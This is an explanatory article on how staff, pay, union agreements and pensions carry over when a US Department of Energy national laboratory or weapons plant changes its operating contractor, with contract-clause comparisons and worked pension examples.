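# What happens to the workforce when a US national laboratory changes its operating contractor

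## Who owns the laboratory and who employs its staff

The United States Department of Energy owns most of its national laboratories and nuclear weapons plants but hires outside organizations to run them. The staff, from physicists to pipefitters, work for these contractors and are not federal employees. When the department occasionally gives a site's contract to another organization, nearly all the staff take jobs with the new contractor and continue their work at the site.

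How well a change of contractor goes depends mostly on contract terms and pensions. It also matters for AI policy because a government that put a frontier AI company (a private developer of the most capable AI models) under contract would want to know whether the staff would stay with the work if the company lost the contract.

### Government property, private payroll

The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the Army's Corps of Engineers had to produce an atomic bomb. The federal government did not employ the physicists who could design one or the manufacturers who could build it, so the Corps contracted with universities and industrial companies. Congress kept this method in 1946 when it created the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of today's Department of Energy. The department's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) traces the present contracts to those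 beginnings, though they have been called "management and operating" (M&O) contracts only since 1983. The organization that holds an M&O contract is the site's operating contractor.

Federal purchasing rules define a management and operating (M&O) contract as one for running a research, production or testing establishment on the government's behalf. The government must own or control the establishment, which must mainly serve the agency's own programs. Only the Department of Energy uses these contracts, though other agencies with the right legal authority could. The department had 24 of them in July 2026, including 16 for laboratories, according to its *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026). The rest covered weapons plants and a few other sites, such as the national oil reserve.

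The government keeps the laboratory's property when the operating contractor changes. Under the Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, which covers Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, the department provides the land, buildings, utilities and equipment that the University of California uses to run the laboratory.

The department also reimburses the contractor's allowable costs, which are those that the contract and the department's cost rules accept, including wages and benefits. The contractor doesn't have to advance the money. It writes checks on a special bank account, and the Treasury covers them overnight. The contractor can also earn a fee on top of its costs. Usually, the department sets goals for a period and pays more or less of the fee depending on how well the contractor met them. A laboratory operator can earn at most 75 percent of the fee that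 the same formula would give at a site that isn't a laboratory, and the department may decide that no fee is appropriate.

Because the department reimburses its costs, a company that takes over a site doesn't have to meet the payroll out of its own profits. This makes it much easier for the company to promise jobs to a few thousand people it has never employed. The department also bears most of the pension bill, so it has its own reasons to care what the contractor promises.

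The Department of Energy says its M&O contractors employ about 100,000 people and it employs about 14,000 itself, or about seven contractor employees for each federal one. These round figures come from a chapter dated February 2026, but the federal figure is probably too high by now. The department's nuclear cleanup office alone shrank from 1,272 federal staff to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, according to Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

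The contractor's employees do most of the department's scientific and technical work, on its land and under its safety and security oversight, but they may not supervise federal employees or decide basic government policy. In a 1982 tax case, the Supreme Court called the department's agreements with its contractors "a unique species of contract" and found that the usual legal terms for agents and principals hardly fit them.

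Under an M&O contract, the staff are meant to stay when the contractor changes. The Department of Energy lists a large workforce "remaining at the site despite change of contractors" among the features of such a contract. Federal purchasing rules give the need for an orderly transfer of people and work as one reason to use it.

### Why the employer is often a company nobody has heard of

Staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, work for Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, a company that exists to run the laboratory. The laboratory's page *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026) lists the organizations that manage the company: the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel, the nuclear manufacturer BWXT and the government contractor Amentum.

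The Department of Energy generally requires the winning bidder to form a company specifically for the contract, and that company may take on other work only as the contract allows. One reason is that the operator handles sensitive government information that its parent organizations have no general right to see. Another is that an operator with other customers might favor them. The parent organizations guarantee the company's performance, so the department can pursue them if the company fails.

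A laboratory operator has to direct research, maintain old nuclear buildings, put up new ones and keep the whole site safe. Few organizations are good at all of that, which is why operators have a mix of parent organizations. Universities and research institutes provide the scientific expertise and engineering firms the industrial expertise, much as in the wartime project. The operator of Los Alamos has two universities and the research institute Battelle as parents. The operator of the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has three industrial contractors and the Texas A&M University System.

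Some laboratories are exceptions because a university runs them directly. Stanford University runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, Princeton runs the federal plasma physics laboratory, and Iowa State runs the Ames Laboratory. The University of California also ran Los Alamos directly until 2006 and Livermore until 2007, so the staff there were university employees with university pensions.

A single-purpose employer, such as Livermore's contractor, has no other business to move its staff to when its contract ends, so they have little prospect of staying with the company.

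### How a contract comes to an end

Most contracts end when their term expires. About two years before that date, department officials prepare options for the Secretary of Energy, who decides whether to extend the contract with the present operator or open it to competition. Under the purchasing rules, the government should usually replace an operator only when it expects a meaningful improvement in performance or cost. Officials also have to consider how a change would affect the site's programs and whether anyone qualified is likely to bid.

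A competed contract can normally run for up to ten years, including options. At some laboratories, a good operator can earn extra years, up to a total of twenty. Under one of the Department of Energy's sample clauses, the contract starts at five years. Two consecutive annual ratings of "Outstanding" add two years, and each further consecutive one adds another year. A rating of "Excellent" leaves the length unchanged, and a rating of "Good" removes a year.

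The department made competition its official norm for operating contracts after its 1994 contract reform report found that operators were staying on indefinitely with few real contests. The department applies this policy loosely. Stanford has held the SLAC contract since 1962, and the department's own list gives no year in which anyone competed for it.

The department can also end a contract early, though it rarely does. It can do so for default, when the contractor has failed to perform, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the contract. The two most recent laboratory changeovers, at Fermilab near Chicago and Jefferson Lab in Virginia, followed ordinary competitions.

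### From award to takeover

Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Newport News, changed operators in June 2026, and its timetable is a fair guide to how these things go. The early steps come from Janney (2026), in *New details emerge on Jefferson Lab transition in June*, and from the DOE Office of Science's *Contract Opportunities Notices*:

- **February 2025.** The department cancels a first search for an operator, begun the year before.
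- **March 2025.** It gives the outgoing contractor, Jefferson Science Associates, another twelve months and announces a new competition.
- **April 2025.** It asks for expressions of interest and holds a meeting for possible bidders.
- **July 2025.** It announces the coming request for proposals, the document that bidders answer.
- **March 31, 2026.** It awards the contract to a new company, SURATech.
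- **April 1, 2026.** The transition period begins.
- **June 1, 2026.** SURATech takes over.

The competition took a year and the handover two months. During the handover, the outgoing contractor still runs the site. Its successor sends out job offers, giving existing staff first claim on the positions, and sets up the payroll and benefit plans needed on the first day.

Larger or more complicated sites get longer transitions. Fermilab, with about 2,100 staff, had a 90-day transition before its new operator took over in January 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards New Contract to Manage and Operate Fermi National Accelerator* (2024). Losing bidders can also delay a transition. After the department awarded the contract for Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina in December 2020, it planned to wait until the formal protest period had passed before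 telling the winner to begin a 120-day transition, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Barring Protest, Savannah River Lab Deal Could Start Sooner, Not Later*.

Staff at Jefferson Lab saw little change. The director, Jens Dilling, kept his post and told reporters in April that "nothing will change" at the initial handover. He said all current employees would stay because federal requirements obliged the new contractor to offer them positions. The department put their number at about 760, and Janney put it at about 840.

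SURATech's takeover was a mild case, because the Southeastern Universities Research Association (SURA), a consortium, controlled the outgoing contractor and is also one of SURATech's two members, alongside Virginia Tech. SURA has been involved in all three of the laboratory's operators since 1984 (SURA, 2026). A promise to keep current employees also does not help those who have already left. The laboratory had cut its workforce by about 7 percent at the end of 2025, for reasons it described as unrelated to the contract.

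### Contracts up for decision

Several more sites reached the same decision in 2026. The biggest is the Savannah River Site, a nuclear materials complex next to the laboratory of the same name. In February the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, asked for bids on a contract worth up to $61.5 billion over about twenty years. *NNSA issues a Request for Proposals for the Management and Operation* (2026) sets aside four months for the transition. Bids arrived in May, and in August the agency used the last option in the existing contract to keep the present operator until September 30, 2027, while it evaluated them. *NNSA Exercises Option for Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, LLC* (2026) gives the reason as the "continuity and stability of the contractor workforce". The agency had apparently not announced a winner by early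 December.

In September the department opened a competition for the contract to manage the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education in Tennessee, which runs fellowships and a radiation emergency center. Responses to the first notice were due on October 7, and the current contract lasts until September 30, 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *DOE Opens Competition for ORISE Management Contract*). The same association of universities has managed the institute since 1992. The contract is technically a "site management" contract rather than an M&O contract.

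Elsewhere, the department kept the existing operator. *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that UChicago Argonne, which has run the laboratory outside Chicago since 2006, received a five-year extension starting October 1, 2026. The DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* describes that extension as non-competitive and lists another for Iowa State at Ames.

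According to the department's July 2026 list, the contracts for Sandia, SLAC, Pacific Northwest, the Princeton plasma laboratory, the Y-12 weapons plant and the Nevada test site all reach their last possible end date during 2027. Some of those operators will probably get extensions, but the department must soon either renew or put out to bid contracts that cover tens of thousands of workers.

### The pension vocabulary

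A new employer can easily match the old one's wages. Pensions are harder to preserve because they build up over decades and a particular employer has to guarantee them.

A *defined benefit pension* promises an income for life, set by a formula that uses pay, age and years of service. Suppose a plan pays 2 percent of final salary for each year worked. An engineer who retires after 25 years on a salary of $100,000 gets

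0.02 × 25 × $100,000 = $50,000 a year.

If she works one more year and gets a 3 percent raise, the sum becomes

0.02 × 26 × $103,000 = $53,560 a year.

That one year added $3,560 to her annual pension. Part of the gain comes from the extra year of service, and part comes from the raise, which applies to all 26 years. Real plans often average the salary over several years and usually pay less to people who retire young. But because salary is multiplied by years of service, the final years of a long career are still worth much more than the early ones.

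A *defined contribution plan*, such as a 401(k), is an individual savings account. The worker and usually the employer pay into it, and the worker invests the money, with no guarantee of what it will be worth. Changing employer does little harm to the account, since the worker keeps the balance and the new company takes over the old one's contributions.

The *plan sponsor* is the employer legally responsible for a benefit plan. When a single-purpose company runs a site, that company is normally the sponsor, even though the department reimburses the cost. When the operator leaves, either someone else becomes the sponsor or the plan stays with an employer that no longer runs the site.

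The last term is *ERISA*, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, the federal law that governs private employers' benefit plans. It sets minimum standards for funding pensions and protects benefits that workers have already earned, but does not require employers to keep offering a pension for future years of work. Government plans, including those of public universities, are exempt. When a private company replaces a public university as a laboratory's operator, the staff therefore move from an employer whose pension plan is exempt from ERISA to one whose plan must comply with it.

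## Who must be offered a job by the new contractor

A term in the new operator's contract, called the hiring preference, gives laboratory staff first claim on their jobs when the operator changes. It requires the new contractor to offer jobs to the incumbent employees, meaning those who work at the site for the outgoing contractor at the changeover.

Some sites' contracts require the new contractor to offer jobs to nearly everyone on the payroll, while others let it first decide which positions it needs.

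### The Brookhaven clause

Under *Clause H.39* at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a physics laboratory on Long Island, New York, the new contractor "shall offer employment to all Incumbent Employees" with "regular" or "term" appointments. Regular appointments have no end date, while term appointments last for a fixed period of more than six months. Part-time staff with either kind of appointment are included. "Temporary" employees, whose appointments last six months or less, get no preference.

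The duty comes with three conditions:

- **Funds.** The successor has to make the offers only if money is available. If Congress cut the laboratory's budget in the same year as the changeover, some offers might never go out.
- **Good standing.** The clause doesn't define this. It presumably excludes someone already facing dismissal, but it leaves the successor some room for interpretation.
- **Work under the contract.** On the day of the takeover, the employee must be "engaged in performance of work" that the contract covers. This matters most where a university runs a laboratory directly and also employs thousands of people who have nothing to do with it.

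The successor also keeps the right to dismiss people for poor performance or misconduct, at its own discretion. The clause uses the word "separating", which suggests that employees must already be on the new payroll, so a successor would have trouble using it as a reason to withhold offers.

The wording is close to standard for the Department of Energy. The department used almost the same text in its request for bids to run the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the national oil stockpile, with a takeover planned for September 1, 2024. It also required the new contractor to transfer the workforce "without break in service", meaning with no gap between employers.

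Other contracts are narrower. Contract text for the Department of Energy's Idaho site counts only regular employees as incumbents, at least for pay and benefits. The department's standard pay clause, *DOE-H-2001 Employee Compensation* (2025), is for several kinds of contract, including those in which the successor must employ "all or part of" the old workforce. The clause itself doesn't require the successor to hire anyone, so an employee has to check the site's transition clause to learn whether to expect an offer.

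### Where the successor decides how many people it needs

NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons branch, uses a different formula, which it calls a right of first refusal. The new contractor must offer a job to a qualified incumbent employee before giving it to anyone else.

NNSA's *Human Resources*, an appendix to the request for bids on the Savannah River Site, requires the new contractor to give the agency an evaluation of the current workforce, a plan for reaching "the right workforce size and skills mix", and an estimate of how many offers it expects to make, all within 30 days of the start of the transition. Within 90 days, the contractor must give incumbent employees first refusal on every position it has itself identified as necessary for the contract. With a four-month transition, the last offers could arrive about a month before the takeover.

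The Savannah River terms can require fewer offers than the Brookhaven clause. Suppose a site has 100 technicians in regular jobs and the new contractor thinks 90 would be enough. Under the Brookhaven clause, it must offer jobs to all 100, if funding is available, and deal with any surplus afterwards. Under the Savannah River terms, it can identify 90 positions as necessary and make only 90 offers. The other ten technicians would have no claim under the first-refusal clause, however good their work.

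The agency's terms don't set a minimum number of job offers, but the successor isn't entirely free to choose whom it hires. The agency sees the staffing plan before the offers go out, and a successor that left out people it needed would soon fail at the work.

The version for Pantex is nearly identical. NNSA's *Human Resources* appendix for that site defines incumbents as those who work "predominantly" in support of Pantex. The qualification was needed because the outgoing contractor also ran the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, and the new contract covered only Pantex. The Savannah River text, which is later, also requires the offer to be in writing and come with a summary of benefits. Under both texts, employees who are offered the same position keep the same base pay.

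### The exception for senior managers

None of these contracts entitles the top managers to a job offer. The government holds a competition mainly to get better management, which the winner could hardly provide if it had to keep the old managers. The Department of Energy expects contractors to fill key positions with proven people from their own operations, according to its labor rules for operating contracts (*Subpart 970.22*).

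At Brookhaven, the exception covers key personnel, the senior managers whose positions are listed in the outgoing operator's contract. The successor may offer them their old jobs, different jobs or no job. If it moves one of them to a different position, it must adjust that person's pay to match.

At other sites, the exception also covers lower-ranking managers. For the petroleum reserve, the Department of Energy added ten more positions to the exception, including the directors of four storage sites, the general counsel and the head of human resources. At Savannah River and Pantex, it covers key personnel and every manager who reports directly to them. A division head who reports to the director could therefore count on an offer under Brookhaven's wording, unless the position is on the list, but not under NNSA's.

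### An offer that staff can refuse

The hiring preference binds only the new contractor. Any employee can turn down the offer and retire, take another job or leave.

Under both of NNSA's appendices, however, a contractor pays no severance to an employee who gets an offer from its successor, so someone who turns the job down can't collect severance as if they had been laid off.

The preference also differs from a transfer by law. In the European Union, a 2001 directive automatically moves employment contracts to the new employer when a business changes hands, and it can also apply when a service contract passes to another company. No comparable US rule covers the Department of Energy's operating contracts.

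The U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which the contract contained no such promise in *National Labor Relations Board v. Burns International Security Services, Inc* (1972). Burns had taken over guarding a Lockheed plant in California from another security company, Wackenhut. It hired 27 of Wackenhut's guards and brought in 15 of its own from other sites. The Court noted that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, had never held that the winner of a service contract must hire all of its predecessor's staff. The Court added that an employer could take on that obligation voluntarily. A laboratory operator takes it on when it signs its contract.

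The new contractor promises the Department of Energy that it will make the required job offers, and the department can enforce that promise. It is much less clear whether an employee who received no offer could sue over it.

An offer does not guarantee a lasting job, because none of these clauses sets a minimum period for which the successor must keep the people it hires, and fixed-term appointments still expire. The Savannah River terms include a full procedure for layoffs. The contractor must consider voluntary departures first, and it needs the agency's approval for a restructuring that may remove 100 or more people within twelve months.

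### Section 3161 and the displaced workers' preference

People who lose their jobs in such a restructuring may have another preference, easily confused with the one that applies when the operator changes. It comes from section 3161 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1993, which Congress passed as the nuclear weapons complex was shrinking after the Cold War. For years, the official text was section 2704 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. Congress repealed that section and restated it as section 6243 of Title 10 on December 18, 2025, according to the notes in PolicyRisk's *Department of Energy Defense Nuclear Facilities Workforce Restructuring Plan*.

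When the Secretary of Energy determines that the workforce at a defense nuclear facility has to change, the law requires the secretary to draw up a restructuring plan in consultation with unions, local governments and others. The plan's objectives include giving staff 120 days' notice and using retraining, early retirement and normal turnover to limit layoffs. They also include giving people whose jobs end preference in the department's own hiring, "to the extent practicable".

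A preference limited to the Department of Energy's own hiring would have helped little, because the department employs relatively few people itself. Its *926.7101 Policy* extends the preference to hiring by its contractors and subcontractors. The contract clause implementing this, the department's *952.226-74 Workforce restructuring and displaced employee hiring preference* (2024), covers people who have lost or will lose their jobs involuntarily, other than for cause. They must also meet the department's eligibility criteria and be qualified for the particular vacancy.

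A welder who loses a job at Pantex could use this preference to compete for an opening at Savannah River. If Pantex instead changed operators, the welder would still be employed, and the new contractor would have to offer the welder the same job there if it considered the position necessary.

Section 3161 also covers fewer places. Its examples include Pantex, the Nevada test site and the weapons laboratories, and it also covers some waste facilities and former weapons sites. It appears to exclude civilian science laboratories such as Jefferson Lab, so it probably would not have helped anyone who lost a job there in the cuts of late 2025.

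### The 2021 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14055 in November 2021, and it remained in place until 2025. It called for a clause in federal service contracts that would require a new contractor to offer jobs to the previous contractor's "service employees", a category from the Service Contract Act, which sets labor standards for those contracts. The new contractor could still decide how many people it needed.

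The order didn't cover contracts to operate laboratories. The Department of Energy's labor rules exclude these contracts from the service contract standards but apply the standards to subcontracts under them. The order might therefore have covered a laboratory's cleaners or cafeteria staff if they worked for a subcontractor, but not physicists employed by the operator.

The executive order may not have helped the subcontractors' staff either. *Right of First Refusal*, a job-board article, reports that the required clause never took effect. That is hard to reconcile with a law firm's prediction, in Mondaq's *Executive Order Underpinning SCA Contractors Right of First Refusal Rescinded*, that the order's repeal would have an immediate impact on service contractors. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the Department of Labor (2025) withdrew the accompanying regulations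 that December. The hiring preference in the operating contracts survived the repeal because it never depended on the order.

### What happens to unions and their agreements

Many workers at nuclear sites, such as electricians, pipefitters and guards, belong to unions. A union can usually expect to keep representing them when the operator changes, but its agreement with the old employer doesn't automatically bind the new one.

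Both rules come from the Burns case. Burns had refused to bargain with the guards' union, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that it had to, because most of the guards it hired came from a group the union already represented and the work was the same. Burns didn't have to honor the union's contract with Wackenhut, because it had never agreed to it. In a 1987 decision summarized by Justia, the Court extended the duty to bargain to longer-established unions.

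At a national laboratory, the hiring preference means that the new contractor will almost always have a duty to bargain with the union, because a contractor that offers jobs to nearly all of the old workforce will almost always end up with a majority of employees from its predecessor. The contractor can't legally avoid this duty by refusing to hire people because of their union membership.

The initial terms of employment are less certain. *Who Mugged the Ordinary Successor Employer?* (Jacob, 2021) explains that an ordinary successor can set its own pay and conditions at the start and bargain afterwards. Under a narrow exception, an employer that plainly intends to keep the existing staff may have to consult the union first. In *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. National Labor Relations Board* (OpenJurist), Boeing avoided that duty because it had no clear plan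 to build a majority of its workforce from its predecessor's employees. An operator that has promised to offer every incumbent a job could hardly use the same defense.

The department adds some requirements. The successor at the petroleum reserve had to review the existing union agreements and contact the unions during the transition. Under the Department of Energy's *970.5222-1 Collective Bargaining Agreements Management and Operating Contracts* (2000), new agreements should provide for settling disputes over their meaning without strikes or lockouts. The department leaves wages to the contractor and the union, but it pays for them. At Savannah River, NNSA will cap the total cost of a new agreement before bargaining begins.

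The 2007 change of operator at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was harder for one union, the Society of Professionals, Scientists and Engineers. Federal labor law hadn't covered the staff while they worked for a state university. A majority of the skilled trades workers had signed up that year for the union to represent them. In October the labor board opened a case concerning 330 craft employees of the new company. The union also filed two charges. *Union Drops Charges Against Lawrence Livermore Laboratory* (Sturla, 2008) reports that they accused the operator of refusing to recognize and bargain with the union.

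Mason (2008) reported in *Lab says it will recognize union* that the company gave way in February 2008 and recognized a unit of 170 plumbers, mechanics and other craft workers. In return, the union dropped the charges. Bargaining began that July, and the two sides reached a tentative first contract in April 2009, according to LLNL The True Story's *SPSE-UPTE and LLNS Management Reach Tentative Agreement on First SPSE-UPTE Contract* (2009). By then the workers had been with the new company for about a year and a half.

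### Five people at a changeover

Suppose a science laboratory changes operator under a contract that copies the Brookhaven clause, and consider five invented people who work there.

A staff physicist with a regular appointment and a good record gets an offer as long as the money is available. Under the Savannah River terms she would probably get one too, but only because the new contractor is likely to consider her position necessary.

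A researcher with three months left on a two-year appointment must also be offered a job, because the clause goes by the length of the appointment, not the time remaining. The clause does not oblige the new contractor to keep him after those three months. If his original appointment had been for five months, he would have no claim to an offer.

**The laboratory director** has no right to an offer. Jefferson Lab's director kept his post in 2026, but under this clause keeping him would have been the new contractor's choice. The new contractor could also offer the director a return to research at a researcher's salary.

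**An engineer on medical leave** is the hard case. She has a regular appointment and is in good standing, but she is at home recovering from surgery on the day of the takeover, so a literal reading of "engaged in performance of work" might exclude her. It is more sensible to read the phrase as describing the job she holds rather than what she is doing that day. Leave and disability laws may also protect her, whatever the clause means. The Savannah River definition avoids the problem because it depends only on whether she was an employee in good standing on the day before the new contract's base period began.

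A subcontractor's technician who has serviced the laboratory's cooling system for ten years has no right to a job with the new operator, because he never worked for the old one. His employer stays the same, and he keeps his post if the new operator takes over the subcontract, as often happens with existing agreements. If the new operator gives the work to another firm, the Brookhaven clause does not require that firm to hire him.

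## How pay, benefits and the pension plan stay with the site

The hiring preference gets incumbent employees a job offer, but other contract terms determine what happens to their existing pay, health insurance and pension. The pension has the firmest protection. The existing plan usually continues, with the successor contractor as its new sponsor. The rules on pay and on benefits for later hires are looser, and the Department of Energy loosened them further in 2025 and 2026.

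### What incumbent employees keep

The Department of Energy's standard clause on pay and benefits is called DOE-H-2001. The current version, from May 2025, gives incumbent employees the following:

- **Their pension plan.** They stay in it as long as they meet its own eligibility rules. If continuing the plan isn't practicable, the successor must provide a comparable one.
- **Other benefit plans.** The successor also takes over the site's other plans, including retiree health care, or sets up comparable ones.
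- **Their years of service.** Someone with 18 years at the site starts with the new company as an 18-year employee.
- **Unused leave.**

The department pays for retiree health care only if the plan requires at least five years of continuous service under a department cost-reimbursement contract immediately before retirement. Someone who worked three years for the outgoing contractor and two for its successor should qualify, because the successor has to carry over the earlier service.

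The May 2025 clause has no rule on base pay. A successor bound only by this clause could offer a technician the same job at a lower salary. It would have little reason to, since the department reimburses wages and the company would usually keep none of the savings. The clause also uses "Incumbent Employees" without defining it, so the definition has to appear elsewhere in each contract.

The Department of Energy's October 2017 version required more of the successor, which had to give incumbent employees "equivalent base pay" for at least the first year and a total benefits package comparable to the old one. It had to give new hires a "market-based" package, competitive with those in the industry from which it recruited.

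Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the cuts in March 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Chris Wright Reforms DOE Permitting Rules for National Labs* reports that Wright wanted to remove pay and benefit rules that no regulation required and that the department didn't need for tracking its pension liabilities. The Department of Energy's *PF 2025-31 Revisions to Employee Compensation* (2025) directed contracting officers, the officials who administer the contracts, to put the shorter clause into existing contracts by June 30, 2025. Contractors must still justify their pay and benefits in annual audits, and the department can refuse to reimburse costs they can't support.

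Individual contracts can be stricter than the standard clause. NNSA's *Section J, Appendix S, Human Resources*, part of the 2026 request for bids at Savannah River, keeps several protections and limits that the standard clause no longer includes.

| | Standard clause, October 2017 | Standard clause, May 2025 | Savannah River terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents' base pay | Equivalent for at least a year | No rule | Same rate when the offer is for the same job |
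| Incumbents' pension | Existing plan or a comparable one | Existing plan or a comparable one | Existing plan or a comparable one |
| Benefits as a whole | Comparable to the old package | No overall test | Market-based |
| New hires | Market-based package | No rule | Market-based package |
| Ceiling on benefit value | 105 percent of similar employers' average | None | 105 percent of similar employers' average |

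### "Equivalent", "comparable" and "substantially equivalent"

These words promise different things, although neither version of DOE-H-2001 defines them.

The 2017 clause required the successor to provide "equivalent" base pay for at least a year. For example, it would have had to pay an accountant earning $90,000 about the same salary during that time. The requirement didn't cover bonuses.

The accountant's benefits had to be "comparable" as a package. The successor could cut her vacation to 18 days and raise her insurance premium but put more into her retirement savings account, and the package might still be comparable. The contracting officer decided whether it was, "in his/her sole discretion", so the accountant had little room to argue that she personally had lost out.

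"Substantially equivalent" seems to be a stricter promise than "comparable". GAO's *Department of Energy* (2008) reported that incumbents would continue to receive their existing benefits "or a substantial equivalent". This most naturally means that each major benefit should be worth about the same as before, even if the details differ. A big cut in the accountant's pension would be hard to reconcile with that promise, even if her new health plan were generous.

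In the May 2025 clause, "comparable" describes only the plans that may replace existing ones, and the clause no longer specifies who judges comparability. The contracting officer probably still judges it in practice, because the contractor's pay system must be acceptable to that officer.

### The 105 percent ceiling

The department also compared contractors' benefits with those of other employers, because a rule that only protected old benefits would give it no way to limit their cost. It made these comparisons under Order 350.1, its 1996 policy on contractors' personnel programs.

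According to GAO, the comparison in 2008 involved an actuarial firm valuing the contractor's whole benefits package against those of at least 15 similar organizations. No more than a fifth of those could be other Department of Energy contractors, which limited the risk that generous benefits at one site would be used to justify them at another. The contractor could instead compare its benefit costs with figures from a national survey. If the result was more than 105 percent of the comparison group's average, the department could require a plan to correct it.

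Suppose that similar employers provide benefits worth an average of $30,000 per employee each year. The ceiling is

1.05 × $30,000 = $31,500.

A contractor whose benefits are worth $33,000 is at 110 percent of the average, or $1,500 over the ceiling. It might raise employees' insurance premiums or offer new hires a cheaper package. (Actual studies use an index of relative value instead of dollars, but the test works in the same way.)

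The result can depend on whether the old pension counts. At Savannah River, NNSA leaves out traditional pension plans that no longer admit new members. If $4,000 of the $33,000 comes from such a plan, the contractor's score falls to

$29,000 ÷ $30,000 = 97 percent,

and it passes. An incumbent can therefore have benefits well above the market average without putting the contractor over the limit.

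Exceeding the ceiling doesn't automatically reduce anyone's benefits. Under the 2017 clause, unless the contracting officer waived the requirement, the contractor had to propose corrections and then had two years or longer to make them. At Savannah River, the successor must submit its proposed benefits and a study of their value within 45 days of the start of the transition. If their value exceeds 105 percent, NNSA may accept a plan to reduce it over time.

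When GAO wrote in 2008, federal cost rules for educational institutions, not Order 350.1, determined which benefit costs the government would reimburse for universities that ran laboratories directly.

### How a pension plan changes sponsors

A traditional pension plan has a set of rules, a trust fund that holds the money, and a sponsor. In the simplest changeover, only the sponsor changes. The new contractor takes legal responsibility for the plan on the day it takes over the site. The money stays in the trust, retirees receive their usual payments, and staff keep earning benefits under the same formula.

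This matters most to people in mid-career. Take the engineer from the earlier example, who has a 2 percent pension and earns $100,000 after 25 years of service. Suppose she stays another ten years and gets a 3 percent raise each year, which brings her salary to about $134,400. If the plan continues, her annual pension will be

0.02 × 35 × $134,400 = about $94,100.

Now suppose the old plan stops counting her service and raises at the changeover, and the successor starts an identical plan from zero. She gets $50,000 from the old plan and

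0.02 × 10 × $134,400 = about $26,900

from the new one. The total is about $76,900, or $17,200 a year less. Both plans use the same formula and count the same 35 years between them, but her later raises no longer increase the pension from her first 25 years.

When the outgoing contractor's pension plan also covers people in its private business, the site's share of the assets and obligations must first move into a separate plan, which the successor can then take over. The Department of Energy calls the original plan a commingled plan. The department's clause requires each member's benefits to be at least as well funded after the split as before it, calculated as if the plan had ended that day. Dividing a fund is much more complicated than replacing its sponsor, as the University of California's changeovers at Los Alamos and Livermore showed.

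Sometimes there is no successor to take over the pension plan, for example because the site is closing. Under the Savannah River terms, the outgoing contractor then remains the plan's sponsor until it and NNSA agree on another arrangement, so it could still be running the plan years after leaving the site. NNSA continues to reimburse the contractor's costs for carrying out the agency's directions.

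Other agencies also transfer plans this way. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2011) found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) required the contractor at one of its research facilities to take over the existing benefit plans. The Department of Energy was unusual mainly because it spent about 90 percent of its budget on such contracts, compared with 1.5 percent at NIH.

### The 2015 policy statement

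The Department of Energy had usually required successor contractors to take over pension plans, and in 2015 the Secretary of Energy made this a formal policy. The *Secretarial Policy Statement on Contractor Defined Benefit Pension Plans* explains that the plans had become "identified with the site rather than a particular contractor". It presents the practice as a way to keep people whose specialized skills take years to learn on the job.

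The policy applies wherever the department required the outgoing contractor to sponsor a defined benefit pension. The next request for bids and the resulting contract must require the successor to maintain that plan and let incumbent employees remain in it. If continuing the plan isn't practicable, a comparable one is acceptable.

Under the policy, the employer may admit new hires to the pension plan or offer them only a savings account. Two chemists doing the same work may therefore have quite different retirement benefits because one was hired a year before the other.

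The employer may also change the plan later. In the engineer's case, it might reduce the pension she earns for each future year from 2 percent of salary to 1 percent. ERISA would allow this, as long as she kept what she had already earned. Under the policy, employers should give "due consideration" to how changes would affect people at or near retirement, but the policy does not prohibit changes that hurt them. Some contractors had frozen their plans by 2011, according to GAO. A freeze can mean closing a plan to new members or stopping existing members from earning further benefits.

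The new contractor must keep the pension plan and let incumbent employees stay in it, but the plan's terms can become less generous over time, so the protection is narrower than employees may assume when they receive a job offer. This protection also depends on department policy and contract language, which a later Secretary could change for future contracts.

### The 2006 attempt to end pensions for new hires

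In April 2006, nine years before the policy statement, the department had tried to stop paying for traditional pensions for newly hired staff.

Its reason was cost. The Department of Energy (2007) calculated that its contractors' pension plans had gone from a surplus of $10.2 billion in fiscal year 2000 to a shortfall of $4.5 billion in 2006. Over the same period, its annual payments into them rose from $58 million to $530 million.

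The Department of Energy's *Contractor Employee Pension and Medical Benefits Policy* (2006), known as Notice 351.1, cited market conditions and investment choices, among other causes. It also noted that some contractors had made their pensions more generous while the plans had a surplus, and the extra benefits remained after the surplus was gone.

The notice had different rules for current and future staff:

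- The department would continue to pay for incumbents' existing pensions and medical benefits.
- By March 1, 2007, at the latest, it would stop reimbursing traditional pensions for new employees. They would get a defined contribution plan worth no more than 105 percent of the market average.
- Contractors would need the Secretary's written approval, and a compelling reason, to get reimbursed for improvements to existing pensions. This included incentives to retire early.

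Incumbents could also choose, once, to move to the new type of plan.

Senators Edward Kennedy and Harry Reid and four colleagues quickly moved to overturn the policy, introducing a bill on May 11, according to Workforce's *Energy Dept. Policy Raises Democrats’ Ire* (2006). Unions objected too. Boilermakers' *DOE proposal would reduce employee benefits* argued that 401(k)-style plans are less reliable than traditional pensions because they depend on the markets.

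Secretary Samuel Bodman suspended the notice for a year on June 19, 2006, less than two months after its approval. In a letter quoted in PLANSPONSOR's *Energy Department Reverses Decision to Cut Pension Benefits* (2006), Bodman still complained of "escalating and volatile growth" in the cost of contractors' benefits. The Department of Energy said in *Suspension of DOE N 351.1, Contractor Employee Pension and Medical Benefits Policy* (2006) that the delay was to consult with Congress and others.

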